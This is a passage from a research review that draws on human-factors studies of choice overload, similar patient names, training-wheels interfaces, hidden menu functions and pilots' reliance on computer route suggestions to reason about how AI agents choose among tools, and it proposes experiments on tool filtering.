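Chernev and colleagues found a significant overall effect once they took these conditions into account. The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because in both the effect depends on the situation. A designer can't assume that 30 options are worse than six without knowing who is choosing and what they are choosing from.

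Very little of the research on choice overload carries over to agents. The experiments mostly measured satisfaction, regret and willingness to choose among products such as jam, where there is usually no correct option. An agent's task usually requires a particular tool, and what matters is whether the agent calls it. Regret and fatigue also have no clear counterpart in a model. A long conversation can lower a model's accuracy, but unlike a shopper's fatigue, this can be fixed by starting a new conversation.

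An agent that declines to call any tool may be doing something like a person who puts off a choice. A researcher could test whether agents decline more often as the list grows, even when the needed tool stays on it. Mistral Large often stopped calling functions on Kate and colleagues' longest list, but probably because it couldn't cope with the length of the text. A person's uncertainty about what they want resembles a vague request to an agent, and distractors similar to the needed tool did the most harm in the experiment with the vaguest requests. Nobody has varied vagueness and list length together, so this parallel remains a guess.

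### Similar names in medical records

Doctors who order drugs and tests electronically sometimes pick the wrong patient. This mistake resembles an agent calling the wrong tool, because the doctor knows what to do but selects the wrong entry.

Jason Adelman and colleagues devised a way to count wrong-patient orders from hospital records. Their software looks for an order that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. Researchers telephoned clinicians soon after such events and found that about three-quarters were real wrong-patient orders. The method misses any error that nobody noticed quickly.

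In *Use of Temporary Names for Newborns and Associated Risks* (2015), Adelman and colleagues used this measure in newborn intensive care. Babies often arrive before their parents have named them, so many records had names such as "Babygirl" followed by a surname. The hospital added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl", and errors fell 36%, from 59.5 to 37.9 per 100,000 orders. The study compared the year before the change with the year after, so something else may have contributed.

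Limiting the number of records clinicians could open had less effect. A randomised trial by Adelman and colleagues (2019) assigned 3,356 clinicians to open either one patient's record at a time or up to four. The error rates were 90.7 per 100,000 ordering sessions with one record and 88.0 with up to four, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was a weaker test than its size suggests, because clinicians who could open four records had only one open in about two-thirds of their sessions.

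Of the human findings, this one has the best support in models. Shen and colleagues found that similar distractors did far more harm than the same number of random ones, which fits the idea that making options distinct helps more than reducing their number. Models may need a different remedy, though. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a tool's name rarely affected which tool a model picked, but the names of its inputs often did. Developers who copy the hospital's solution and rename only the tools may therefore see little improvement.

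### Training wheels

A designer can disable a menu's dangerous items without removing them. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers did this with a commercial word processor in the 1980s, disabling functions that beginners seldom need but that often lead them into trouble. People learned more efficiently with this "training wheels" version in two experiments, one in which they learned by trying things out and another in which they followed a manual.

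In another test of the same idea, people who learned on the full word processor spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the training version blocked. Those who started on the training version learned faster and did better on a later test of how well they understood the program.

A stricter design allows only one action at each point. In *Prompting, feedback and error correction in the design of a scenario machine*, Carroll and Kay built four versions of such a system for a word processor, with different kinds of prompts and corrections. Beginners got started more easily on these than on the full program. The version that combined prompts with automatic correction was particularly efficient.

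The scenario machine closely resembles a causal filter that shows one tool at a time. Both work because someone has already planned the steps, so they are of little use to a person or agent whose task the plan doesn't cover.

The benefits to learning mostly don't transfer to agents. A beginner who has practised safely can move on to the full program, but an agent normally starts each session with the same abilities it had in the last one. The time saved on recovering from mistakes may transfer better. Most of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested did better when the software blocked a suspicious call.

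Carroll and Carrithers's training-wheels interface blocked error-causing functions that beginners could do without. Most tool filters choose what to block differently. A relevance filter, for example, tends to remove the tools an agent is least likely to call by mistake. A developer could instead search an agent's logs for tools it often calls by mistake and seldom needs, then block those first.

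Training-wheels designs also tend to grey out blocked functions rather than remove them, so users can still see them. OpenAI's "allowed tools" setting similarly keeps blocked tools visible to a model. This might avoid one drawback of filtering, if agents plan better when they can see tools they can't use yet. An experiment could give agents the same permitted tools and either hide the others or show them as blocked. None of the studies described so far makes that comparison.

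### Functions that users don't know about

Hiding functions can make a menu quicker to use but leave people unaware of what they are missing. Findlater and McGrenere (2007), in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, therefore proposed measuring how easily people can find functions and how aware they are of the ones they haven't used, as well as speed. Judged on speed alone, a menu tailored to someone's habits can look like a success even if that person never learns that the program offers a better way to do a task.

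Among 53 Microsoft Word users, many wanted their unused functions tucked away, but most were uncomfortable with removing them completely.

Menus can also guide people without hiding anything for long. A thesis from the University of British Columbia, *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces*, tested a method called ephemeral adaptation. The items the user is predicted to want appear immediately and the rest fade in a moment later, with every item in its usual place. People worked faster with this menu than with an ordinary one or a closely related adaptive one. The thesis also found that moving predicted items to the top of a menu was more likely to be worth the disruption on a small screen.

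The screen-size result plausibly carries over to a model's limited input space, since a filter helps more when the full list barely fits. Fading has no counterpart, because a model receives the whole list at once. A developer could mark the likely tools or put them first, but agents are biased towards early positions, so putting tools first would make agents more likely to choose them as well as saving time.

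Not knowing about hidden functions is probably a bigger problem for agents than for people. Someone who can't find a command in Word may remember it from another program, ask a colleague or open the full menu. An agent may have only the tool definitions it was given. In Mazhar and colleagues' study, agents such as GPT-6 Luna sometimes misjudged even the tools they could see, so agents are unlikely to be better at guessing which tools are hidden.

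Tests with missing tools measure the effects of unawareness but don't measure awareness directly. To follow Findlater and McGrenere's measure more closely, researchers could let an agent work with a filtered list of tools and then ask it which other functions it believes the system has. Comparing its answers with the registry would show whether the agent failed to search because it thought there was nothing to find or because it didn't think of searching.

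### Pilots and a computer's bad advice

A suggestion can change someone's decision even if every other option remains available. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 airline pilots, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying behind them. Each pilot had to reroute a simulated flight around bad weather in four cases, with one of three versions of a planning program:

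1. The pilot drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, time and best altitudes.
2. The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
3. The computer also suggested a route automatically as soon as the case began.

All three versions gave pilots access to the same weather data, and no pilot had to accept a suggestion. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the suggested route or, in cases 2 and 4, a route on the same side of the storm.

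| Case | The computer's suggestion | Drawing only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable and short, but close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Better than going the other way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor, between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Slightly shorter, but on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In case 2 the suggestion helped. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group hadn't checked the wind map, so they didn't realise they would face strong headwinds.

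The third case was designed to make the computer suggest a risky route. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it sent the plane through a gap between storms that could easily close. Four of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion took this route, compared with one of the ten who drew their own routes without help. This is the study's best-known result, but it is weak evidence. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about 30% of the time if the suggestion had no effect.

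The evidence is stronger in the first case, where the difference in routes was statistically significant. Pilots who drew their own route had to decide on each leg in turn, so they zoomed in on where the route passed the storm. Many then allowed for error in the forecast and kept further away. Most of those who received a suggestion looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. All of these routes were acceptable, so the suggestion did no harm here, but it changed which facts the pilots examined.

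In case 3, nine of the ten pilots given the automatic suggestion still worked out detailed alternatives on both sides of the weather, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and returned to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that the western route was preferable.

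Having pilots do all the work themselves didn't solve the problem. One who drew routes unaided in case 3 went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the better western route required. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call the underlying problem brittleness, meaning that a system that usually gives good advice will sometimes fail badly because its designers can't foresee every situation. A tool filter is brittle in the same way when a request differs from those it was built for.

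Researchers have largely not tested whether agents rely on a filter's suggestions as the pilots did. Praise in a tool's own listing swayed the models in Wang's experiments, and other models' wrong answers had a similar effect in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*. But an agent might treat a filter's ranking differently.

A direct test would show an agent every tool, mark an unsuitable one as recommended, and compare its choices with those it makes from an unmarked list. A second test, based on the flight study, would show one group of agents the shortlist immediately and have another group first write down what the tool must do and what information it needs. If agents behave like the pilots, the second group should notice more often that the suggested tool doesn't fit.
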